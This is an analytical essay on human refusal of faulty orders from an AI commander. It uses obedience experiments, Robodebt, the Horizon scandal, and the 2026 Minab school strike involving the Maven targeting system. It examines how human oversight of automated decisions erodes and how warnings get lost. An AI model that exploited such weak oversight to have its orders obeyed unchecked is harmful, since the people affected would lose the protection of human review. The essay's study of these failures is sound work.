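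The format probably misled people because, when analysts had to write reports themselves, a finished one was decent evidence that somebody had spent time with the sources. A chatbot can produce the same headings and phrasing in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the contents.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints part of CNN's report on how far the preparations went. All four sources said the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air.

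Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The second claim is hard to assess because nobody knows how China would have responded. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered its questions.

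Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive gives a reason for the closer look. If officials always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the last layer was a genuine review and would have a fair chance of catching the next such error. If they looked only because somebody happened to be curious that day, the next error might get through. CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before.

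In September, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the incident and a strike on Minab in Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they write that professional standards "should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Having more people read the finished report could not have ensured that. A rule requiring someone to compare the report with the original manifest would have been more likely to work here, but Schuler reports that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

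The case is only partly relevant to an AI at the top of a chain of command, because the report came from an analyst below the people who acted on it. The officials who stopped the operation could reject the report without disobeying a superior, and they could find out how the analyst had produced it. If an AI above them had ordered the boarding, they would have had a duty to obey and might have had no access to its reasons.

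The comparison does hold for the way a document gains authority as it passes from office to office. Most of the offices that handled the report presumably had no manifest to check it against, so they relayed its claim about the cargo. An order from an AI could pass down a chain of command in the same way, with each office assuming that an earlier one had checked it.

An AI commander would also read such reports. It might accept the false claim about the cargo and order a boarding. Officers who had already seen the report could easily take the order as confirmation, although the report and the order both rested on the same chatbot's mistake.

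## Refusing an AI's order

Suppose an engineer has seen that the bridge is down, and the regional command still orders a convoy across it. Although the fault is known, the convoy will stop at the bridge only if the engineer, or the captain leading the convoy, is willing to refuse the order.

### Authority that depends on consent

Chester Barnard, the president of a New Jersey telephone company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it, whoever signed it. He thought people accept an order when they understand it, believe it fits the organisation's purpose and their own interests, and can carry it out.

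An AI commander would need its subordinates' consent at least as much as a human commander does. It could order the military police to arrest a captain who refused an order, but the police would have to obey too. If everyone below the system stopped obeying at once, it could still issue orders but would have no way to enforce them.

Barnard also noticed that people don't weigh every order. Within what he called a "zone of indifference", they obey without asking whether the order has authority. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, adopted the idea in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) as the "zone of acceptance". Inside the zone, subordinates set their own judgement aside and treat an order as reason enough to act. Organisations could hardly work otherwise, since a hundred engineers repairing bridges would get little done if they debated every order.

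In 1951 Simon built the zone into a simple model of employment. A worker accepts a wage *w* and in return lets the employer choose any action *x* from an agreed set *X*. The worker agrees because they care little which action in *X* the employer picks. Whether an order falls inside the zone therefore depends largely on how it affects the person who carries it out, and a disastrous order may do that person no harm. Drivers ordered to leave their trucks in the garage have less work that week, while the villages across the river run out of food. The drivers would probably put up more resistance to an order to cross a collapsed bridge, because they would be in danger themselves.

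Routine probably widens the range of orders that people accept without question. After 500 sensible orders from a planning system, few people will think hard about the next one. Barnard advised executives not to issue orders that people would not obey, because refusals undermine authority. A system trained on records of which orders people carried out might learn to do the same, and refusals would then become rarer without the orders getting any better. An AI commander would still need people's consent for every order, but they would give it almost automatically.

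### The price of saying no

Refusing also serves the subordinate less well than it serves the organisation. Suppose that refusing a sound order would damage the captain's career, a harm of 10, while carrying out a faulty one would do the captain a harm of only 2, because the captain could say they were following the order. If *q* is the chance that the order is faulty, the captain does better to refuse only when 10 × (1 − *q*) is less than 2 × *q*, that is, when *q* is above 83%.

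For the organisation, carrying out a faulty order might do ten times as much damage as holding up a sound one. It would then want the captain to refuse whenever *q* is above 9%. When *q* is between 9% and 83%, a self-interested captain will obey orders that the organisation would prefer them to refuse. In the earlier example, an operator with a doubt and one scout's report of a problem had a 42% chance of facing a faulty order, which is near the middle of this range.

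These consequences are invented, but the imbalance between them is realistic. Major Hering lost his Air Force career for asking a question, even though he hadn't refused anything. Barnard thought colleagues add to the pressure to obey, because most members of a group benefit from a working chain of command and resent anyone who threatens it.

### The duty to disobey

The law reduces this imbalance for some orders. Soldiers have a legal duty to follow orders, but also a legal duty to disobey illegal ones (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*). *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) gives commands to harm innocent civilians as an example of orders that people often expect subordinates to question or even override.

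Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an order can excuse a war crime only if the accused was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful under the statute.

In October 1956, Israeli border police acting on orders shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers who were returning to Kafr Qasim from work, unaware of a new curfew. The court that convicted eight of the policemen held that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it, meaning that anyone can see it is wrong without legal training. Some other commanders given the same order let late villagers go home, so people in the same chain of command can differ a good deal in their willingness to refuse.

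Most malfunctions would not produce a manifestly unlawful order. An order to send a convoy over a bridge, replace a unit that has stopped answering its radio, or keep trucks in a garage is lawful even if it is a terrible mistake. Even the forbidden order to cross the provincial border would look lawful to the engineers. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier's private conscience is no defence for disobeying a lawful one.

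Bad data can also hide a crime. If a system lists a hospital as a barracks, the order to shell it looks like an order to shell a barracks. The gun crew would have a duty to refuse if they knew the truth, but they couldn't learn it from the order. The duty to disobey works best when the wrong is visible to the person with the weapon, as it was at Kafr Qasim. It gives little help to someone who only suspects that a lawful order is wrong.

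### Whether a machine can give an order

Under the U.S. Army's rules, an AI system can't hold command, so its output alone is presumably not a military order. It gains legal force when an officer adopts it, by signing it or by issuing a standing order such as "follow the route on the screen". In a minotaur team, where an AI directs the people, a soldier who ignored the route would be disobeying the officer who issued the standing order.

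The officer who wrote the standing order never saw the particular instruction that a captain may want to refuse. Suppose the AI orders a convoy through a minefield. A captain who refused could argue that the officer never meant the standing order to cover this, and would probably be right. But the captain would have to argue this afterwards, to people who might know by then that the minefield was a mapping error and the road was safe.

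People would also have to answer for the result, since the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. Obvious candidates are the officer who adopted the output and any commanders who knew, or should have known, that the system was producing criminal orders and did nothing. The soldier who carried out the order may also be liable. The court's statute allows a defence of superior orders for orders from a government or a superior, but it is unclear whether an AI's unsigned instruction would count as an order from either. If it did not, a soldier who obeyed an AI could be in a weaker legal position than one who obeyed a colonel, which would be a good reason to ask for a human signature.

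### Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence on how people respond to harmful orders comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran in the early 1960s. His volunteers thought they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on. The Psychologist recounts that 26 of the 40 people in one version continued to the highest level, two steps beyond a label that warned of danger.

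The voltage rose in small steps, so there was no obvious point at which the orders became unacceptable. An AI's orders could gradually move outside the zone of acceptance in the same way. Critics have since used Milgram's records to argue that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real, which would make 65% an overestimate of how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

In two of the variations in Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974), participants were more likely to refuse when someone else openly opposed the order to continue. When two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, none of 20 did, and nearly all stopped as soon as the experimenters disagreed. Subordinates might therefore find it much easier to refuse an AI's order if an officer openly contradicted the AI, even if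 the officer had no power to cancel the order.

### Robots in charge

Several experiments have replaced Milgram's experimenter with a robot. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), a University of Manitoba study, compared how people obeyed a human and various machines during a tedious task. Two of the researchers describe the original version in *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014). Participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, although the researchers had told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Anyone who tried to quit heard up to four increasingly insistent prompts, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The experimenter was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot with a childlike voice.

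*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) followed Milgram's experiment more closely. A professor or a robot told participants to give what they believed were electric shocks to someone in the next room. For ethical reasons, the experiment stopped at the tenth button, or 150 volts. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) returned to renaming files, this time with a robot called Pepper.

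*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) used a more military task. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles and could move on to a test when they felt ready. A coach urged them to keep practising the first four times they tried to move on, and the fifth attempt ended the session. The final analysis covered 60 civilians and 91 cadets from the U.S. Air Force Academy. The coach was a human, a Nao robot, a modified Roomba or, for cadets only, a robot about six feet tall called Baxter.

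| Experiment | Measure of obedience | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Renamed files for the full 80 minutes | 86% | 46% (Nao) |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Pressed all ten shock buttons | 90% | 90% |
| Maj and colleagues | Obeyed while renaming files | 75% | 63% |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Extra practice after first asking to stop | 21.5 minutes | About 10 minutes |
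| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Extra practice after first asking to stop | 27.6 minutes | 8 to 11 minutes |

People usually obeyed the robot less than the human, but many still obeyed it. The cadets, who had military training and were used to a strict chain of command, were no more compliant towards robots than the civilians were, although Haring and colleagues did not test that difference statistically. The habit of obeying officers may not transfer fully to machines.

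The cadets' human coach, however, was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the participants were probably first-years, so she may have had real seniority over them, which no robot had. The robots also gave poor guidance. Every 25 images, participants saw a made-up score just above the pass mark, yet the coach told them to keep practising. Several complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped. Even so, participants practised for several more minutes when a robot asked them to, and looked for vehicles as diligently as those with a human coach.

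The robot's appearance seems to matter less than one might expect. People complied no more with Baxter than with a vacuum cleaner. In the Manitoba experiments, obedience ranged from 38% under a disc-shaped robot to 50% under a computer server with lights and sound. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. An AI commander would probably have no body, but everyone below it would know its place in the chain of command.

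### What such small samples can show

Grzyb and colleagues tested only 20 people in each group, and 18 in each obeyed to the end. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in obedience runs from about 21 percentage points higher with the robot to 21 points higher with the professor. The result is good evidence that people will hurt someone on a robot's instructions, at least when the robot works for a university, but weak evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor.

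The experiment also left little room for a difference between the professor and the robot to appear. Science in Poland reports that the refusals came late, at buttons 7 and 9 under the professor and twice at button 8 under the robot. An experiment that stops at 150 volts can't show whether people stop obeying a robot sooner than a human when the demands become extreme.

The 12-point gap in Maj and colleagues is just as uncertain. The paper's summary describes obedience to the robot as "notably lower", while Maj calls it "slightly lower" in an account by SWPS University. A study would need about 230 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size.

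The amount of work people did may be more informative than whether they quit. Under the robot they renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 under the human, and took an average of 82 seconds per file instead of 23. A few very slow participants probably inflated the 82 seconds, because 224 files at that pace would take five hours. Still, people can refuse by working slowly, without saying no. An army that distrusted its AI commander might do the same, which would weaken the effect of sound orders as well as faulty ones.

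### The people behind the robot

In each of these experiments, a human institution backed the robot. The researchers recruited the participants and introduced the robot, and in Manitoba a hidden person controlled it from the next room. A participant could reasonably think that the robot was passing on the university's instruction to rename the files. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the Manitoba researchers as saying that people may shift the role of authority from the robot to a person.

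An institution may not need much prestige to be obeyed. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, varied whether a Milgram-style experiment took place at a university and whether its stated purpose was science or marketing. In every version, obedience stayed close to Milgram's levels. But even a marketing study has people behind it who seem to know what they are doing.

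The university's backing of the robot makes the experiments more relevant to an AI in a chain of command, because the army would back the system in the same way and could also punish disobedience. The experiments can't show whether people would obey an AI they knew had escaped its owners' control. A public announcement that the government no longer backed the system might remove most of its authority.

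Some Manitoba participants took the robot's odd demands as a sign that it was malfunctioning. People need this kind of suspicion to override an AI, but it did not reliably lead participants to refuse. Some kept renaming files for the robot and said afterwards that it might have been broken. Others argued with it, offered compromises, and then often went back to work. Participants faced no punishment for leaving and had little reason to think the task was useful.

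Applying these percentages to a real headquarters would be risky. The robots had no record of good decisions, whereas an AI commander would probably have earned its position with one, which should make people more obedient. But renaming a file is a minor task, and people might resist much harder if an order endangered their lives.

### Less obedience to good and bad instructions

People's lower obedience to machines would be more useful if they refused mainly the bad orders. In online experiments with about 1,700 participants, people followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. In one experiment, participants decided how much to cut a single parent's pay, and their supervisor told them to cut it by more than average, saying that single parents miss more work. Participants moved about 24% of the way towards the supervisor's figure when the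 supervisor was an AI, and 31% when it was a human.

But Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found the same reluctance when the advice was ethical. They attribute it to people worrying less about how an AI will judge them. If so, the reluctance has little to do with whether an instruction is sound, and people would ignore an AI's warning about a collapsed bridge as well as its order to drive over one.

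### Giving, relaying and receiving orders

In the robot experiments, the person who heard the instruction also carried it out, whereas most people in a long chain only pass orders on. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have studied how passing orders on affects people's sense of agency, the feeling that they cause their own actions and the effects of those actions.

They measured the sense of agency partly by asking participants about it and partly with a test of time perception. In the test, participants press a key, hear a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimate the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. Some psychologists think the test partly measures beliefs about cause and effect.

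In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could give the victim a real, painful shock, which earned €0.05. In one condition the agent chose freely while the commander watched, and in the other the commander decided and the agent obeyed.

In the first experiment, which had 35 usable participants, agents' ratings of their own responsibility fell from 89% when they chose freely to 41% when they followed orders, and their average estimate of the delay rose from 437 to 487 milliseconds. Commanders rated their responsibility at about 82%, but their time estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) or only watched (475). On this measure, commanders did not gain the agency that agents lost. The commanders may have known they ought to feel responsible without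 feeling it very strongly.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediary's position, which matters most here. Participants either decided whether to order a shock or relayed an experimenter's order to someone else who pressed the button. They rated their responsibility at 81% when they decided and 56% when they relayed. They ordered shocks in about 40% of trials when free to choose, and relayed the experimenter's shock orders 82% of the time.

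Some participants still refused when their role was to relay orders. Of the 40, 12 disobeyed on some trials, 10 of them by withholding shocks. However, the participants could see the victim's hand twitch on live video and had nothing to fear from the experimenter. A staff officer three levels above a convoy doesn't see the people affected and has a career to protect. Milgram had found a similar effect of distance. When volunteers only did a supporting task and somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

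### What this would mean for a long chain

A longer chain of command gives more people a chance to refuse an order, but each may feel less responsible for the result. Suppose one officer who felt fully responsible would refuse a harmful order 30% of the time. If four officers relay it instead, and each refuses 5% of the time, the chance that at least one refuses is only about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The longer chain is more likely to produce a refusal only if each officer refuses more than about 8.5% of the time.

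In Caspar's experiments, the person who chose the shock accepted most of the responsibility when asked. An AI at the top of the chain would take that person's place, and every officer below it, including the general who signs the order, could feel like an intermediary. The general would still be legally accountable, but that may not feel the same as having made the decision.

Refusal could become rarer still if machines also carried out the orders. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Dishonesty is not the same as violence, and developers can build refusals into a machine. But an army that replaced its gun crews with machines would lose any chance that a crew would look at the target and refuse to fire.

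Military training might weaken or strengthen people's sense of agency, depending on its type. In 2020, Caspar and colleagues compared first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with civilian students. The civilians' time estimates suggested more agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The cadets' estimates hardly differed, because their sense of agency was low even when they were free to choose. It made no difference whether the orders came from a captain in uniform or a civilian scientist.

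A second experiment compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets who had trained as officers for about five years. The privates had served for about as long as the senior cadets but resembled the first-years, while the senior cadets resembled civilians. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training restores a sense of agency by making people accountable for their decisions. The study compared different people at one point in time, and the senior cadets were also far better educated than the privates, so training may not be the whole explanation.

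If the suggestion is right, officers who spend years passing on an AI's decisions might gradually develop a sense of agency more like a private's. It is unknown whether that would make them less likely to refuse a bad order. Caspar and colleagues could not test the link between agency and refusal because hardly anyone in their experiments disobeyed.

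## Getting a warning back to the top

An engineer who refuses to drive over a collapsed bridge may save one convoy, but if headquarters never learns why, the planning system will send the next convoy over the same bridge. Years can pass between detection, when somebody knows the system is wrong, and correction, when the organisation stops acting on the error.

### How warnings get lost

Warnings travel up a chain of command through people whose job is partly to shorten reports. A regional command that receives 40 messages a day has to leave most of them out of its summary, and it will tend to drop the ones that seem minor or doubtful. If each of four offices passes on 70% of the warnings it receives, only 24% reach the top (0.7⁴). Staff will also have softened some of those, because it is safer to tell a superior that a route may need checking than that the system is wrong.

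Complaints can also look like isolated cases. Imagine a company with 10,000 branches, where theft causes about 100 unexplained cash shortages a year and a software fault begins to cause another 100. Fifty area managers look after 200 branches each. The average manager used to see about two shortages a year and now sees about four, but one manager in seven would see at least four in an ordinary year by chance, so none of them has much reason to blame the software. Head office would have overwhelming evidence, but only if somebody there added up the shortages.

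Managers who have staked their reputations on a system have a reason not to do that calculation, and their motive to resist the evidence grows over time even as the evidence gets stronger. In the first month, admitting a fault might only require an apology. After five years, it might mean reopening thousands of decisions and explaining why they dismissed the earlier complaints.

The organisation will usually expect whoever objects to prove the fault. That can be reasonable, since many complaints about a good system are mistaken. But the proof is often in records that the system keeps and the complainant can't see. If the planning system has wrongly recorded a bridge as intact, an engineer's report that it has collapsed will conflict with the system's log.

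### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on it in 2023.

The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. When the two sets of records disagreed and the person didn't supply details, the scheme divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

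Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated many such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for pay records. The welfare agency then left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Those who had lost their payslips or never saw the letter could end up with a debt based on their average income.

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the responsible minister that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet ministers soon afterwards said that no new legislation was needed, so the warning was lost before the decision even though it had reached a minister.

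Others noticed the problem once the letters went out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain how the scheme was raising false debts. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, so the ruling settled one person's case without creating a precedent. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

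The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman's report criticised how the department treated people but did not resolve whether averaging was legal. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. In 2018, an outside law firm gave the department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

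Two test cases brought by Victoria Legal Aid ended the practice. In the first, the department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero before a judge could rule. In the second, it found that Deanna Amato owed almost nothing, but her lawyers still sought a ruling on whether the original debt had been lawful. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that it would probably lose. In November the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone, and a week later it consented to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

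That was nearly five years after the first legal advice. The software had done the averaging as its designers intended, but when the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Horizon

Most British post offices are small branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999, the Post Office gave them Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu that calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch seemed short, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. It also investigated and prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters itself for theft or false accounting.

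Some of the shortages existed only in the software. In 2015, an employee at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded receiving £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, the employee pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the money four times. The branch then seemed to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu's records showed that the same fault had affected 88 branches since 2010.

Subpostmasters had noticed such problems almost from the start. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, reported unexplained shortages in 2000 and refused to accept responsibility for them. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Many others later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. Meanwhile, Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors. In 2004, after an independent expert found that the system at a branch in Cleveleys was defective, the Post Office settled the case confidentially.

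The Post Office's prosecutions gave it more and more reason to defend Horizon. In 2010, a senior manager named Rod Ismay wrote an internal report that advised against an independent review, partly because he thought any sign of doubt about Horizon would force the Post Office to halt its criminal cases. But those cases were a strong reason to hold a review, because it might have shown that the people being prosecuted were innocent.

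The law also made Horizon hard to challenge. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then removed that requirement, so courts presumed a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters usually had no access to the error logs that might have provided such evidence.

Outside scrutiny took a long time to work. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012, but ended their work in 2015 after they criticised the Post Office. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting over the next two years but went on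 defending Horizon.

Bates and 554 others then sued together. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon had created false shortages many times. He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. In 2024, after a television drama about Bates caused public outrage, Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single Act.

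The public inquiry into Horizon, chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in 2025. It estimated that about 1,000 people had been wrongly convicted and about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that the system's data were always accurate.

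### What transfers to an AI

Robodebt relied on simple division and Horizon was ordinary bookkeeping software, so neither was a modern AI. They had no formal command over anyone, but they had a good deal of effective command because demands for money went out unless somebody intervened.

Warnings got lost because of people and incentives, so they would probably get lost with an AI as well. Proving an AI's error might be harder. A payslip could disprove an averaged income, and a judge could declare the averaging rule unlawful for everyone. But an AI planner's mistakes might follow no rule that anybody could state, and its developers might retrain it before a complaint was reviewed. The managers could then truthfully answer that the faulty version was no longer in use.

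AI could also help by reading every complaint and finding a pattern that fifty area managers miss. But an AI at the top of a chain would be reading complaints about itself. If it had wrongly concluded that the engineers' reports were unreliable, it could discount their complaint for the same reason. Headquarters would therefore need someone else to count such complaints.

The welfare recipients and contractors who won in Australia and Britain could sue. A soldier would find it much harder to take a bad order to court, and the people it harms might be foreigners in a war zone.

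### The school in Minab

The United States military had a warning years before it struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

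Other counts differ. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives at least 157, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Iranian health officials cited by ProPublica put the toll above 165. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media reports of 168 children and 14 adults killed, 182 in total. A UN communication in July gave 168 as the total number of dead, so part of the gap may come from someone mistaking a total for a count of children.

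The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the building had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Workers had also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war.

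One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

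The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An analyst could detect every error and still have no working way to correct the target list.

Commanders did receive a more general warning. Common Dreams relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the software the military used to develop its targets. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

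The two accounts are consistent. The 2019 note was specific enough to save the school but never reached anyone who could remove it from the list. The alerts reached people with that authority, but an alert about old data doesn't show which building is now a school, and is easier to ignore when many other targets have old data too. If the software had attached the analyst's note to the alert, a commander would have had a much stronger reason to stop.

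Other checks might have caught the error. The military has an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90% the teams that help commanders avoid civilian deaths. These teams help draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that no such specialists had assessed the Minab site.

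### The dispute over the AI's part

The American military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, to help plan the strikes. Maven combines data from many sources and can suggest and rank targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said they relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

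Three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the compound had probably been on a target list people compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that an AI was unlikely to have made this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

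Bloomberg's later account gave Maven a larger role. Its sources said Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. The sources agreed that the underlying records were wrong, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered the strike.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to update the record, and Maven then appears to have based a recommendation on it. If staff took the recommendation as confirmation that the site was military, they were counting the same evidence twice. Opinio Juris similarly objects to treating AI as a separate source of error when it is one part of a larger targeting system. Bloomberg's account is more detailed but relies on anonymous sources, so it is uncertain how far staff deferred to Maven.

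Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that a human always made the final decision on what to strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed this was true of Minab. Neither statement settles who had effective command, because a person could have approved the target without any independent information about the building. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

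Albergotti also reports that human reviewers normally looked over targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. The software was most useful for finding changes that people had missed, but it normally ran only after someone had become suspicious.

### After the strike

Cohen reports that within a week, two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible for the strike. In a third stage, analysts normally study all the relevant intelligence to find out more fully what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered that stage, an omission Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

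The sources offered a motive. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment by the DIA had contradicted President Donald Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House and Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. An official told Cohen instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the incident needed a deeper inquiry. Both explanations could be true, but either way, other analysts could see what had happened to the director after his agency reported unwelcome findings.

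Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although the material could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. It received the investigation's report in April, but the Pentagon had not published the findings by late November. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm.

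The software changed before the public record did. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven by September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

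These changes address part of the problem. Maven no longer depends on a reviewer becoming suspicious first, and public information might well have revealed the school. But a person still has to correct the official database, because Maven can't. Another flag would also do little good if commanders in a hurry could bypass it, as they reportedly bypassed the earlier alerts.

### Correction from outside

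In each case, somebody inside or close to the system knew about the problem years before the organisation changed course.

| Case | Early warning | Change of course | Delay | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, late 2014 | November 2019 | About 5 years | Test cases in court |
| Horizon | Subpostmasters' complaints, 2000 | December 2019 | About 19 years | A lawsuit by 555 people |
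| Minab | Analyst's note, 2019 | Software changes by September 2026 | About 7 years | The deaths at the school |

Courts succeeded in the two civilian cases after insiders had failed, but courts had also convicted hundreds of subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon. A lone defendant in a criminal trial looked like an isolated case and usually couldn't see Fujitsu's records. The 555 claimants could show a pattern, obtain internal documents and pay for a technical expert. In Australia, the department could treat each of Carney's rulings as applying to a single debt, but the Amato case threatened the whole scheme.

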